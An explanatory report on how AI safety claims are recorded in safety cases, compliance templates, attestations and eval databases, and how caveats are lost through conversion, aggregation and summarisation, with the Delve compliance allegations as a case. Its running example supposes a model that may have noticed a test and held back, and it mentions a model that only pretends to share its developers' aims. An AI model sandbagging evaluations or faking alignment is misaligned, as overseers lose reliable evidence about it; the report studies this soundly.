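Translating from GSN also changes the status of some statements. SCSC sensibly maps a GSN assumption to a claim with the status "assumed", but it maps a justification to a claim with the status "axiomatic". In GSN, a justification is only the author's rationale. If the engineer wrote "Fifty attempts is enough for a test of this kind" to explain a choice, the translated version would mark it as axiomatically true, and a reader who saw only the data might reasonably conclude that it needed no further support.

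In *ArgumentReasoning Connection to AssertedInference is Underspecified in SACM v2.3*, which OMG lists as an open issue, Wheeler points out that the specification does not define how to store a drawn connection between an inference and its explanation. The explanation is also an optional field. Wheeler searched a machine-readable version of SACM from 2022, which predates the final text, for rules restricting what each link may join, and found none. The final text says evidence links must start from a reference to evidence, but software that validated arguments against the 2022 file alone would accept an evidence link that did not start from one.

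### Recording doubts on purpose

A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. The two transcripts are an example. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) explain why people writing a safety case should look for defeaters. A traditional case gives only reasons to believe its main claim and relies on human judges, who are fallible and prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits their existing beliefs.

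Assurance 2.0 is an approach to safety cases that treats defeaters as a normal part of the argument. Rushby and Bloomfield (2021) proposed it in *Assurance 2.0*, partly because engineers saw traditional assurance as slow, costly and an obstacle to innovation. Its standard of justification comes from philosophy. In Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance*, a belief is well justified if no new information would make us revise it or, more realistically, if we cannot imagine any that would. In practice, the people writing a safety case search for defeaters and try to defeat each one, and the case isn't finished until they have defeated them all.

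SRI, the research institute where Rushby works, distinguishes exact defeaters from exploratory ones. An exact defeater states the negation of a claim, such as "the model can do the prohibited task". Refuting it supports the original claim, so an author can argue by eliminating the alternatives. An exploratory defeater is a looser worry, such as "the model may have noticed the test and held back". The author must eventually refute it or accept it as a residual risk, one that remains after everything the developer has done. A refuted defeater can stay in the case as commentary, so later readers can see that someone considered the problem.

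This would be an improvement for the prohibited task. The engineer could not settle the matter by filing the two transcripts. The developer would have to either rerun the test in a form the model was less likely to recognise or sign a decision to accept the doubt. A database should record these two outcomes separately, because both close the defeater but only the rerun adds evidence.

A lazy author can meet the rule by recording no defeaters, because the case then has no undefeated ones. A conscientious author who records twelve and resolves eleven fails it, so a gate that counts open defeaters would reward the lazy author. The rule works only if someone other than the author also searches for defeaters.

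### Computing new claims from old ones

Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, a paper for the AAAI conference in 2026, wants software to build safety cases and keep them up to date. Developers who release a new model every week cannot rewrite a long document each time. Zhao's Composable Assurance Framework stores each piece of evidence as a Formal Safety Assertion with six parts:

FSA(A) = (P, D, M, v, E, C)

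*A* is what the assertion describes, such as a model or a dataset. *P* identifies the property, *D* describes it for human readers, *M* is the metric and *v* is its value. *E* is the evidence, which includes a link to the test log and a cryptographic hash of *A*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. *C* is the context, a list of conditions under which the claim holds. In Zhao's example, an image classifier has a robustness of 0.85 under a named attack, and the context consists of the network type, the dataset and a software version.

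The hash addresses one of the engineer's caveats. An assertion about the earlier version would include that version's hash, so a program could detect that it did not match the released model.

Three kinds of rule then produce new assertions.

**Propagation** applies when a process *T* turns an artefact *A* into a new one. A function computes the new artefact's assertion from the old assertion, F′ = f(F, T). Zhao says the function must reflect new risks. For example, a dataset may have the assertion "contains no personal information: true". A model trained on that dataset gets a score between 0 and 1 for resistance to leaking its training data, rather than inheriting the "true". The developer measures this resistance by attacking the model.

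**Aggregation** combines parts that work side by side. Zhao joins two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 in a voting system and, as a conservative rule, gives the system the lower score. That score may still be too high. If a tied vote counts as a failure, the system is only sure to succeed on inputs that both models handle, and these could be as few as 40 per cent of all inputs if the models fail on different ones.

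**Dependency** makes one assertion rely on others. In Zhao's formula, a chatbot's "truthful" assertion is valid only if the assertions about the accuracy of its documents and the quality of its search have been verified. Zhao's sample release gate treats these necessary conditions as sufficient, although a chatbot can find an accurate document and still misreport it. Developers can also change the definition of "truthful" without editing the gates that use it, which Zhao counts as an advantage. This saves work, but it also means that somebody could weaken the definition and every gate would then enforce the weaker property under the same name.

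#### The chatbot case study

Zhao follows one chatbot through these rules. Its original 8,000 documents have a factual accuracy of 0.95. The developer adds 2,000 documents from a less reliable source, with an accuracy of 0.80, and the software computes a weighted average:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

The new assertion lists an accuracy of 0.92 for the combined collection. Nobody has tested that collection, but the property has the same name as in the assertions for the original sets. The record links to both of them by hash, so a consumer who follows the links can discover this. The average is also reliable only if the two sets were scored the same way and users draw on all the documents equally. People who mostly ask about the new material will get an accuracy nearer 0.80.

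Next, the software checks the search model's training log. If the validation loss (error on held-out data) stayed below 0.05 for the last ten rounds, the software records an assertion that training finished properly. It counts the search model's scores only if this assertion is present, which excludes good results from a broken training run.

After release, a monitoring program samples 1,000 answers and finds that the factual error rate has risen from 2 to 5 per cent. The system alerts an engineer because the rate is above the 3 per cent limit, and automatically reinstates the previous version of the chatbot because the rate is also above 4 per cent. Reinstating it may not help much, since Zhao attributes the errors to users asking about topics that the documents cover poorly, and an older version is unlikely to cover them better.

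Zhao offers the case study as a proof of concept. It shows how the parts could fit together, but does not test whether developers would write good rules or whether the framework catches more problems than an ordinary review.

#### What happens to the assumptions

The six parts do not include assumptions. The closest part is the context, but Zhao gives no rule for what happens to the context when assertions are combined. If one model's test allowed only a calculator and another's allowed a web browser, the context of the combined assertion could list both tools, one of them or neither.

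Propagation is riskier for the prohibited task. If the developer trains the tested model a little further before releasing it, a good propagation function would require a new test. A function written for convenience would instead copy the success rate of 0.0 into a new assertion with the released model's hash, removing the mismatch that showed the test was run on an earlier version. This would violate Zhao's principle that the function must reflect new risks, but no check enforces that principle.

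The framework offers a good remedy. The developer could write "the test tools match the tools in use" as a separate assertion and make the claim of inability depend on it, just as search scores depend on proper training. The claim would then fail whenever the assumption did, though somebody still has to think of the assumption first. For judgements that software cannot make, Zhao proposes signed expert reviews that a gate can require alongside the test results, and suggests letting the value field hold a confidence interval.

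### Templates, and a critique from safety engineers

Templates can help developers avoid leaving things out of a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* offers a library of templates built from three kinds of claim, five kinds of argument and seven families of evidence, such as test results, formal proofs and data from real use. The categories may overlap. Four further patterns cover recurring problems with AI, including abilities that developers discover only after training, comparisons with an existing system when no correct answers exist, models that keep changing, and decisions that depend on a threshold.

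The pattern for changing models addresses the caveat about earlier versions. Many companies build products on a model that another party maintains and may update without notice, so a safety case can end up describing a version that is no longer in use. The library includes plans for three programs: a builder that would update the case after each round of testing, a validator that would let outside assessors check it, and a registry that would share approved versions between agencies. The case study, of an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders, illustrates how to use the templates but does not show that they lead to sounder arguments.

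Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, are wary of turning safety arguments into fixed rules. Their larger complaint is that the AI field has adopted the term "safety case" without most of the method. In established industries, work on the case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Most cases for frontier AI, they argue, are made after development and amount to saying that the developer tested the model and found nothing wrong. To show that an aircraft engine is safe, engineers cite both its test results and the decisions that made failure less likely.

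The 50 attempts are open to this objection. The argument would be stronger at its weakest point if the developer had also removed instructions for the prohibited task from the training data, because that would give some reason to think the model couldn't do the task even if it had recognised the test. The comparison with aircraft is limited, however, because engineers specify what an engine does, while AI developers often learn what a model can do by testing it. Safety cases for AI will therefore have to rely more on tests of the finished system than safety cases for aircraft do.

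Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published CAE template in which evidence directly supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument in between. They are right that the leap is enormous, but GSN, the notation they use, also permits a direct link from goal to solution, so a validator would have accepted the same leap. Their own example starts from the goal that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument then covers two dangers: the misuse of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear knowledge, and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. For each, it requires evidence from development, deployment and the period afterwards. Because the evidence comes from published research on various systems, the example shows how a good case is structured but does not establish that any particular model is safe.

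### Whether structure improves rigour

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case, which BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed the year before, had missed the fire hazard responsible. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years, and the work became a matter of completing paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and about 30 per cent "unclassified", and Haddon-Cave found that it did not disclose how many when it presented the work to the ministry.

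Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. The Nimrod case suggests that better data fields may not prevent this. Its record already had a status for unresolved hazards, and people had filled it in. But somebody left out those doubts when describing the work to the customer, and the customer did not go back to the record to count the unresolved hazards.

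Faulty reasoning is also common enough in safety cases that researchers have catalogued it. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease, 2006) is based partly on a survey of real safety arguments. Its categories include circular reasoning and the omission of key evidence. The taxonomy is intended for safety professionals who may have no training in logic.

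Defenders of structured arguments reply that explicit structure makes such faults easier to find. SCSC describes a diagram that assigns different reliability levels to a machine's main and backup protection systems. A reader can see that nobody has justified the difference and can ask why it is there. Buhl and colleagues likewise expect that writing out the argument will help developers and outsiders spot gaps in a risk assessment. This is plainly true for some faults, because a program can detect a circular argument or an unsupported goal, and a reviewer, human or AI, can examine one link at a time.

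An assumption that nobody wrote down is harder to notice than a goal without evidence, because only the missing evidence leaves a visible gap in the diagram. If the engineer had forgotten that the tested model was an earlier version, the goal structure for the prohibited task would have looked tidier and more convincing.

Studies have not settled whether safety cases are effective. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but acknowledge that industries adopted them because they seemed sensible, and that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking. Buhl and colleagues add that most practitioners consider them effective, and that the nature of risk makes better evidence hard to produce. Serious accidents are rare, so a regulator could wait decades to learn whether safety cases had prevented any.

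BlackBerry QNX's experience suggests that searching for objections may matter more than the diagram. The company, which makes software for safety-critical systems, used to prepare its arguments in two forms, according to its *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*. One followed the format that external auditors expected. The other, meant to convince the company's own safety engineers, was a network of probabilities that could express doubt. The company later extended its GSN diagrams with eliminative argumentation, in which authors try to rule out reasons for doubt, and reports that this "changed the face of GSN completely".

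## Compliance templates and declarations of conformity

A compliance record is essentially a list of requirements with a status beside each one, so unlike a safety case, it doesn't have to contain reasoning. Somebody may then sign a declaration of conformity, a formal statement that a product or company meets the requirements. Companies have long used such records to convince customers and governments that they protect data properly, and software now fills in much of the paperwork. An AI developer that wants a routine way to report safety tests could easily adopt the same method.

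### From a requirement to a status

NIST, the US government's standards institute, publishes a format for these records called the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL). In the case of the prohibited task, the steps might go like this:

1. The requirement is a rule from a law, a contract or the company's own policy: "Released models must not carry out the prohibited task."
2. A control is a measure meant to meet the requirement: "We test every model on the prohibited task before release."
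3. An assessor turns the control into statements that someone can check. Under NIST's guide for assessors, as The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5 2.4.3* summarises it, the assessor must judge each statement either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied".
4. An observation records what the assessor saw, which may be evidence for or against compliance.
5. A finding is the conclusion that the assessor draws from the observations and any risks. It can include a status.

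The meaning shifts at the second step, because the requirement is about the model and the control is about the developer. Suppose the model completes the task three times in testing and the developer releases it anyway. The control is still "satisfied" because the developer ran the test, but the release breaks the requirement. A better control would be "we release a model only if it never completes the task in testing". Nothing in OSCAL distinguishes the two controls, because both are just text with an identifier.

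Software can do the later steps by itself. Lula's *Assessment Results* describes a tool that runs automatic checks and turns its observations into findings of "satisfied" or "not-satisfied". In its diagram, one observation contributes to two different findings. This sensibly avoids repeating work, but a reader who counts the findings may overestimate the evidence. For example, the same 50 attempts could produce one "satisfied" for the prohibited task and another for "the model follows company policy".

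OSCAL also allows a set of results to omit observations and findings, though it must identify the controls under review, according to lmodel's *Class*, an outside rendering of the format. If a program treated a control's presence in the file as evidence that the control was satisfied, validation could not catch the mistake.

### The 50 attempts as "satisfied"

In simplified notation, the engineer's result might look like this:

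Observation O1 is a test in which the model never completed the prohibited task in 50 attempts, which is too few to rule out occasional success. The model had no internet access and could not run code. The developer ran the test itself, on an earlier version than the one released. In two transcripts, the model seemed to notice that it was being tested.

Finding F1
  objective:    The model does not complete the prohibited task
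  status:       satisfied
  based on:     O1
```

All five caveats are still in the observation, but none of them affects the status, so a gate that checks only the status would release the model.

"Satisfied" is also a stronger word than the "pass" in the engineer's results database. "Pass" implies a test, so a reader might think to ask which one, whereas "satisfied" describes the requirement without mentioning a test.

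The status has no value for "probably satisfied" or "satisfied for the earlier version". However, NIST's guide also allows an assessor to choose "other than satisfied" when there was not enough information to decide. An outside assessor worried about the two transcripts could reasonably do that here, and the gate would then fail closed, meaning it would refuse to proceed when information is missing.

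However, OSCAL shortens the phrase to "not-satisfied", which looks like a finding that the model did the forbidden thing. A developer filling in its own record will be reluctant to choose that status when it only has doubts. A third status for insufficient evidence would let the gate block the release without suggesting that the model had failed.

### FedRAMP and machine-readable evidence

The largest experiment with this kind of record is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which vets cloud services for US government agencies. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025) explains that FedRAMP long relied on large sets of controls and static documents, and that this manual process struggled to keep up with constantly changing cloud software.

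FedRAMP 20x, which began as a pilot in 2025, uses automated evidence and continuous reporting. Companies show that they meet Key Security Indicators. Schellman's *FedRAMP 20x Decoded* (2026) describes this as a shift from checking individual controls to demonstrating the intent behind them. For example, where a company would previously have described its login policy in a document, software might now check every day that all administrators need a second form of identification to log in.

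By late 2026 the pilot had become part of the formal rules. The Consolidated Rules for 2026 cover both 20x and the older route, Rev5 (Aprio, *A Guide for Certified Cloud Service Providers CSPs Rev5 to FedRAMP 20x*, 2026). Knox Systems (2026), a vendor in this market, reports that FedRAMP finalised the rules on 24 June, allowed companies to adopt them from 4 July, and will make them mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027.

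Companies on the Rev5 route face a smaller change. FedRAMP announced that it would require some of their data in machine-readable form but most of it in semi-structured text, and would stop accepting Word and Excel files.

Machine-readable does not necessarily mean OSCAL. According to OSCAL Foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026), companies first submitted OSCAL files in 2022, FedRAMP shut the work down in 2025, and it left OSCAL to industry in 2026. FedRAMP's proposal RFC-0024 included OSCAL, but only for Rev5. Knox Systems writes that RFC-0024 "mandates" machine-readable packages by 30 September 2026, but FedRAMP published it as a request for comment, which could not impose a deadline by itself. The final rules may have adopted that deadline.

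The second 20x pilot suggests that structure helps most when people also explain their evidence. FedRAMP found that reviews went significantly faster when submissions had consistent schema files. They also went faster when companies explained concisely what each piece of evidence was for and defined what would count as a failure, and when the assessor had reviewed the code behind the automatic checks. Reviewing the code would be valuable for AI tests too, because somebody who read the scoring program for the prohibited task might notice that it scores crashes as good behaviour.

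Continuous checking works less well for model behavior than for security settings. A program can directly read a setting that requires administrators to use a second form of identification, but a developer has to infer from samples whether a model will do a prohibited task. Fifty attempts a day would soon produce a large sample. But if the model never had internet access during those attempts, thousands of failures would provide no more evidence about a model with internet access than the first 50 did.

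### A CycloneDX attestation, field by field

CycloneDX is a format for software bills of materials, which are inventories of a product's components. It can also store attestations, which are statements by an identified party that something meets a requirement. CycloneDX's *Attestations* includes a worked example that gives far more room to express doubt than a status of "satisfied". The table shows how the prohibited-task result might fit into that example.

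| Field | What it holds | The 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement about a named target | The released model does not complete the prohibited task |
| Evidence | Material that supports the claim | Report on 50 attempts |
| Counter-evidence | Material that counts against it | The two transcripts |
| Conformance score | How fully the target meets the requirement, from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Confidence score | How sure the assessor is, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
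| Rationale | The reasons for each score, in prose | Small sample, no internet access, earlier version |
| Expiry | The date after which the evidence lapses | The planned date of the next release |
| Signatory | A person who affirms the whole declaration | The developer's head of safety |

The record also shows whether the assessor is a third party, so it can capture the caveat that a developer tested its own model. The two scores are useful because they separate the claim that the model meets the requirement from the confidence in that claim, though somebody still has to choose the numbers. A signature shows who vouches for the record, but not whether the record is true.

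None of the eight appears to be required by the JSON schema for version 1.6. A producer can submit a claim without evidence, or a conformance score without a confidence score. If a producer lists a signatory, however, the schema requires either a digital signature or both an organisation's name and a link to a signature held elsewhere. In CycloneDX's example, the chief executive signs digitally and the chief operating officer's entry links to an image file.

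The example consists mostly of placeholders, so it would be unfair to judge it as a real attestation. It does show how much a consumer has to check for itself:

- The attestation refers to "counterClaim-1", but the list of claims contains only "claim-1". A reader who looks for the objection will not find it, and a schema check of fields and types would not notice.
- Counter-evidence sits in the same list as evidence, and so do the plans for fixing problems. The claim's references show which is which, so anyone who exports the list alone will turn the two transcripts into support, as the careless export of the safety case did.
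- The evidence expired on 25 May 2023, and the claim has no expiry date of its own. The consumer has to follow the reference and compare the date with today's.
- "Confidence rationale here" is an acceptable rationale as far as the format is concerned.

### What AI laws ask developers to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 includes a Model Documentation Form for this purpose. The form covers the model's name and release dates, architecture and size, licence and intended uses, training method and types of training data, and the computing power and energy used in training. Marks beside each entry show whether the information is for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or companies that build products on the model.

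Some answers are tick boxes, such as the kinds of input a model accepts. Others are free text, often with a suggested word count, which creates mild pressure to fit the format. One entry is for evidence of the model's identity, such as a cryptographic hash, which could reveal that a test was run on an earlier version.

However, the form has no entry for the result of a test like the prohibited task. For models that may pose a systemic risk, the code puts such results in a separate safety report that the company sends to the AI Office. A complete form is therefore not a declaration that a model is safe, although someone compiling a database might carelessly record it as one.

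California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to the engineer's result. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It can include this information in an ordinary system card, the long document that usually accompanies a release. The developer must also publish its general approach to such risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. It can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows.

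Neither law prescribes a machine-readable format for safety claims. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 uses the phrase, but for marking AI-generated content and for a public database of high-risk AI systems. Newer laws elsewhere, or later guidance under these two, could still set a format for safety results. For now, anyone who wants the disclosures as data has to convert them from prose, and whoever writes the converter decides which caveats to include as fields.

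SB 53 may offer some protection against safety claims that lose their limits when entered in a template. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. "Misleading" could in principle cover a claim that is literally true but omits its limits. The exception would probably protect an engineer who picked the nearest value in a drop-down list. Because the rule applies to developers, it would not cover an unrelated website that copied the entry.

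### The allegations against Delve

A dispute over data-security certificates shows how badly a compliance template might fail. Delve, an American start-up, sells software for obtaining such certificates. Its founders left MIT to build it, and it soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve of faking its customers' compliance, which Delve denies.

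Most of the accusations concern SOC 2 reports, in which an independent accountancy firm gives its opinion of a company's security. A Type II report covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. The company describes its own systems, but the auditor has to design and run the tests and write the conclusions.

In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) writes as an employee of a former Delve customer who investigated the company with people from other customers. Their main source was a spreadsheet linking to draft reports, which Delve had left open to the public. Delve's chief executive acknowledged the exposure in an email to customers at the time, but called the claims about the company's reports false.

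The leaked files included 494 SOC 2 reports. One sentence about security software appeared in 493 of them, as did an oddly worded sentence about cloud architecture. These matches do not show that whole reports were identical, but DeepDelver alleges that customers typically supplied only a short description, two diagrams and a signature, and that the rest came from a template.

The allegation about timing is more serious. Some drafts still had blanks for the customer's description and signature, but according to DeepDelver they already contained the auditor's tests, results and final opinion. Somebody had apparently tried out the system by entering "g" as a company name, which also produced a draft with a page headed as the independent auditor's report.

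All 259 Type II reports shared the same test conclusions. Each stated, for example, that the auditor could not test how the company deletes departing customers' data, because no customer had left. Under a control about cybersecurity insurance, each also stated that there had been no cyber incidents.

DeepDelver compared 322 public "trust pages", on which Delve's customers display their security measures. Of these, 321 listed the same 51 controls. The author's company could publish a fully populated page before doing any work, and the page later listed a penetration test (a simulated attack by hired experts) that never took place.

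#### A required field with a default value

The part of the account most relevant to schemas is a form for recording board meetings. DeepDelver reproduces the form's structure, which requires attendees, a date, minutes and an approval. The minutes field is pre-filled with a page of generic text, including "Review of key financial metrics", and has blanks for action items and the next meeting's date. DeepDelver admits that the author's company accepted this text for a meeting that never happened.

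A required field is supposed to prevent omissions, but a default value can make them easier, because the record is complete before anyone has done anything.

DeepDelver describes the claims spreading further through an AI tool that answered customers' security questionnaires. The tool answered about 70 per cent of the questions using the company's policies, which were themselves templates. A sentence that nobody had checked could therefore become the answer to a specific customer's question. The author's company knew that some of the answers were false and kept quiet, so its part in the laundering was no longer innocent. Some customers asked for proof, while others only ticked a box.

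#### Delve's answer

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* rejects the central accusation. Delve describes itself as an automation platform that does not issue compliance reports. It says that licensed auditors test the controls independently and issue the final reports and opinions, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It expects reports to overlap because many customers adopt a fixed set of controls based on common standards, and it attributes the report templates to the auditors. It describes the board minutes as starting points that customers are responsible for correcting. According to Infinity Compliance (2026), the company added in April that it had "never signed an audit report".

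The response reasonably answers some of the allegations, but it does not explain why drafts with blank company descriptions would already contain an auditor's test results.

#### What templates can explain

Template reuse alone could explain the repeated sentences, shared grammatical errors and identical lists of controls. Small software companies use similar cloud services and face similar risks, so a standard list may well be better than one each company writes itself. A list of controls to aim for is harmless. It becomes a false statement when a page presents as complete controls that the company has not started, and fraud if somebody does that knowingly in order to deceive.

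The pre-written conclusions are harder to judge. A draft that already reads "no exceptions noted" might be a bad template that an auditor later corrects, or auditors might sign the text without doing the tests, which would be much more serious.

The sentence about departing customers gives some idea of how likely it is that the drafts were accurate as they stood. Suppose that each of the 259 companies had a 99 per cent chance of losing no customers during its audit period, which is generous. If the companies were independent, the chance that none of them lost any would be

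0.99²⁵⁹ ≈ 0.07

or about 7 per cent. At a 90 per cent chance each, it falls to roughly one in 700 billion. So the sentence was almost certainly false for some of these companies, and the question is whether it stayed in their final reports. DeepDelver compared one company's draft with its final report and found that only the auditor's digital signature was new, and claims that the others followed the same pattern.

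Anyone with the leaked files can count the repeated sentences, but establishing what an auditor examined before signing would take the auditors' working papers or testimony from the people involved. The allegation that Delve marked employees as trained and their laptops as secure when the employees had done nothing rests mainly on the anonymous author's account. If true, the alleged conduct would be fabrication, which template reuse would not excuse.

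#### The legal position

The Tech reported that Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, has dropped the company. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, Delve is also a defendant in *White and Beltran v. Mercor*, a 2026 lawsuit over a data breach at another company. As of early December 2026, no criminal charge, court ruling or settlement over the allegations was publicly known, though this does not rule out an investigation.

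IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certificates are flawed, liability may fall on the Delve customers that relied on them. DeepDelver gives fellow customers a similar warning, since each published its trust page under its own name.

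## What is lost when claims are copied, merged and summarised

A well-documented claim can lose most of its documentation as people and programs copy it into other systems, even when nobody intends to mislead. Suppose the engineer has written the careful version of the *Every Eval Ever* record, with the sample size, the confidence interval, the list of tools and a note about the two transcripts. Over the next few months, a customer converts the record into its own format, a website displays the score, a search tool gathers every report of the test, and a language model summarises the results for a manager.

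### Converting between formats

A converter uses a list that matches fields in one format to fields in another. If the new format has no field for something, the converter drops it. If the new field is coarser, different values become the same value. If the new format requires something that the old record lacks, the converter has to invent it.

All of this can happen to the result of the 50 attempts. Suppose the customer keeps its compliance records in OSCAL and wants a finding with a status. The record gives a success rate of 0.0 but no pass mark, so the customer's programmer who writes the converter has to choose one, perhaps "satisfied if the rate is below 1 per cent". The programmer has then set a safety threshold, probably without thinking of it as one. The caveats could go into the text of an OSCAL observation, but only if the programmer also writes code that turns an interval and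 a list of tools into sentences.

The status does not include the number of attempts. If somebody converts the finding back into *Every Eval Ever*, the sample count will be blank, and a reader may blame the developer for leaving it out. A chain of conversions preserves only the information that every format in it can store, even if the last format can store more.

A converter can also reverse a result. A lower success rate on the prohibited task is better, but a CycloneDX conformance score of 1 means that the target fully meets the requirement. A converter that copied the success rate across as the conformance score would give the engineer's model a 0 and give a perfect score to a model that did the prohibited task every time. A developer would soon complain about an error that lowered their model's score, but might not report one that raised it.

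A programmer can easily find dropped fields by converting a record to the other format and back, then comparing the result with the original. The test record needs to contain some caveats, because a record without any would come back intact even if the conversion drops them.

### A score with a link

Hugging Face, a site where developers publish AI models, launched Community Evals in February 2026 so that anyone could report a benchmark score on a model's page. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a converter that sends scores there. Each score sits in a small text file that has to name the dataset, the task and the value. The converter fills in four fields:

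| *Every Eval Ever* field | Hugging Face field | The 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's address on Hugging Face | Dataset | Missing, because the test is private |
| Name of the evaluation | Task | prohibited task |
| Score | Value | 0.0 |
| Time of the evaluation | Date | Missing, because the engineer left it out |

It then links to the full record. The sample size, the interval, the tools and the developer's role in the test appear only there.

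The prohibited task's score could not reach the model's page this way today, because the task has no public dataset and the converter handles only four benchmarks, all of which test knowledge or reasoning. If the format were extended to safety tests, the page would show a score of 0.0 for the task, with a badge linking to the source.

Linking a score to its record is much better than giving a bare number, since both people and programs can follow the link to every caveat the engineer recorded. But people use model pages and leaderboards largely to avoid opening individual records, and they have little reason to open one when the safety score is perfect.

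The score may also be hard to interpret. *Every Eval Ever* records whether lower is better and what the minimum and maximum scores are, but the converter's list includes neither. EvalEval's example file gives a score of 96.8 on a mathematics test, while the example in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* gives 0.412 on GPQA. Readers used to exam results will guess that the first is a percentage and the second a fraction. On the prohibited task, a score of 0.5 could be a fraction, meaning the model succeeded in half its attempts, or a percentage, meaning it succeeded in one attempt out of 200.

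Hugging Face's format has an optional field for notes, and the documentation's example is "no-tools". That would be the right warning for somebody planning to give the model internet access. Notes are not on the list of fields the converter fills in, so a person would have to add the warning.

#### What "verified" means

The badges also need careful reading, because "verified" means different things on the two sites. On Hugging Face, it means that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own computing service using the Inspect testing software. On EvalEval's site, according to EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark*, it means that the results came through an account associated with the organisation that submitted them. The Hugging Face badge is better evidence that a run took place as described. Neither badge requires the tester to be independent of the developer, so the engineer's employer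 could earn EvalEval's checkmark by uploading its own test of its own model.

Another badge, "community", marks a score that somebody has proposed but the model's owner has not yet merged into the page. If the owner merges the score, it no longer qualifies for the badge, and readers may lose the sign that an outsider submitted it.

Owners can also reject proposed scores or hide results on their own pages. They need some power like this, if only to remove spam. But if an outside tester repeated the prohibited task, saw two successes in 50 attempts and posted the result, the developer could hide it and the page would still show 0.0.

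### One test that looks like several

By now the results of the 50 attempts are recorded in several places. The developer has uploaded a record, the customer has a finding, the model's page has a score, and a volunteer may have copied the result from the developer's published report. Each version names a different publisher, so a search tool that counts publishers will report that four sources agree, and a program that adds up sample sizes could count the same attempts several times. The merged record no longer shows that all four versions come from one test. Links between the records could have preserved that information.

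Removing duplicates carelessly causes the opposite error. Before posting a score, EvalEval's converter looks for existing scores with the same dataset and task. It marks the new score as already present if it finds an identical one, and flags a conflict if it finds a different one. This check is sensible for exams, where two separate runs seldom get exactly the same score, but on safety tests zero is a common result. An outsider who repeated the prohibited task and also saw no successes would appear to have submitted a copy, and the page would lose the independent confirmation that the engineer's test lacked.

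#### Greenberg's citation network

Medicine has an unusually well-measured case of a claim gaining authority through repetition. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The belief is that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. Greenberg searched 766 papers and found 242 that discussed the relevant molecules. These contained 675 citations on the subject: 636 supported the belief, 18 were neutral and 21 were critical. A colleague checked the extracted text and citations for 17 per cent of the papers, including all those with original data.

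Ten papers with original data mattered most. Four supported the belief. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. The other six weakened or contradicted the belief. The ten papers received 214 citations, 94 per cent of which went to the four supportive papers. Two of the six critical papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, so the bias seems to have been against the findings rather than the people who reported them.

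Review articles produced much of the growth in citation paths, the chains of citations that lead from one paper to another. Greenberg found that by 2007 there were 220,553 supportive paths and only 28 critical ones. Four reviews by a single research group, none of which contained new data, lay on 95 per cent of all the paths.

The path count exaggerates the imbalance. If every new paper cited all the earlier ones, the number of paths back to the first paper would double with each new paper, even if every author had read the evidence carefully. The citation counts are a fairer measure, and they are still heavily imbalanced, with 636 supportive citations and 21 critical ones.

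Some statements also became firmer as they were cited. One paper suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Three papers also cited a study as confirming the belief, although it had found none of the protein in three of its five patients.

Greenberg tested whether the neglect mattered by simulating a network in which papers supporting the belief also cited the critical findings. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked as authorities under the kind of calculation search engines use to rank web pages. The study covers a single belief and depends on how Greenberg read each statement. It examined how the belief spread but did not test whether it was true.

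The closest parallel to the 50 attempts is the two papers that probably shared their data. A reader who compared those papers carefully might have noticed the overlap. Two database entries with different publishers and one number each offer much less to compare.

### Summaries by language models

A manager who asks for a summary wants most of the detail removed, so a good summary can drop caveats. It is harder to judge whether the summary makes a broader claim than the original.

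Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested this on ten models, which wrote 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes, all of which could happen to the engineer's result:

| Change | The original | The summary |
|---|---|---|
| A specific group becomes a general category | The earlier version failed in 50 attempts | The model fails at the task |
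| The past tense becomes the present | The model did not complete the task | The model does not complete the task |
| A description becomes advice | The developer saw no successes | Companies can deploy the model |

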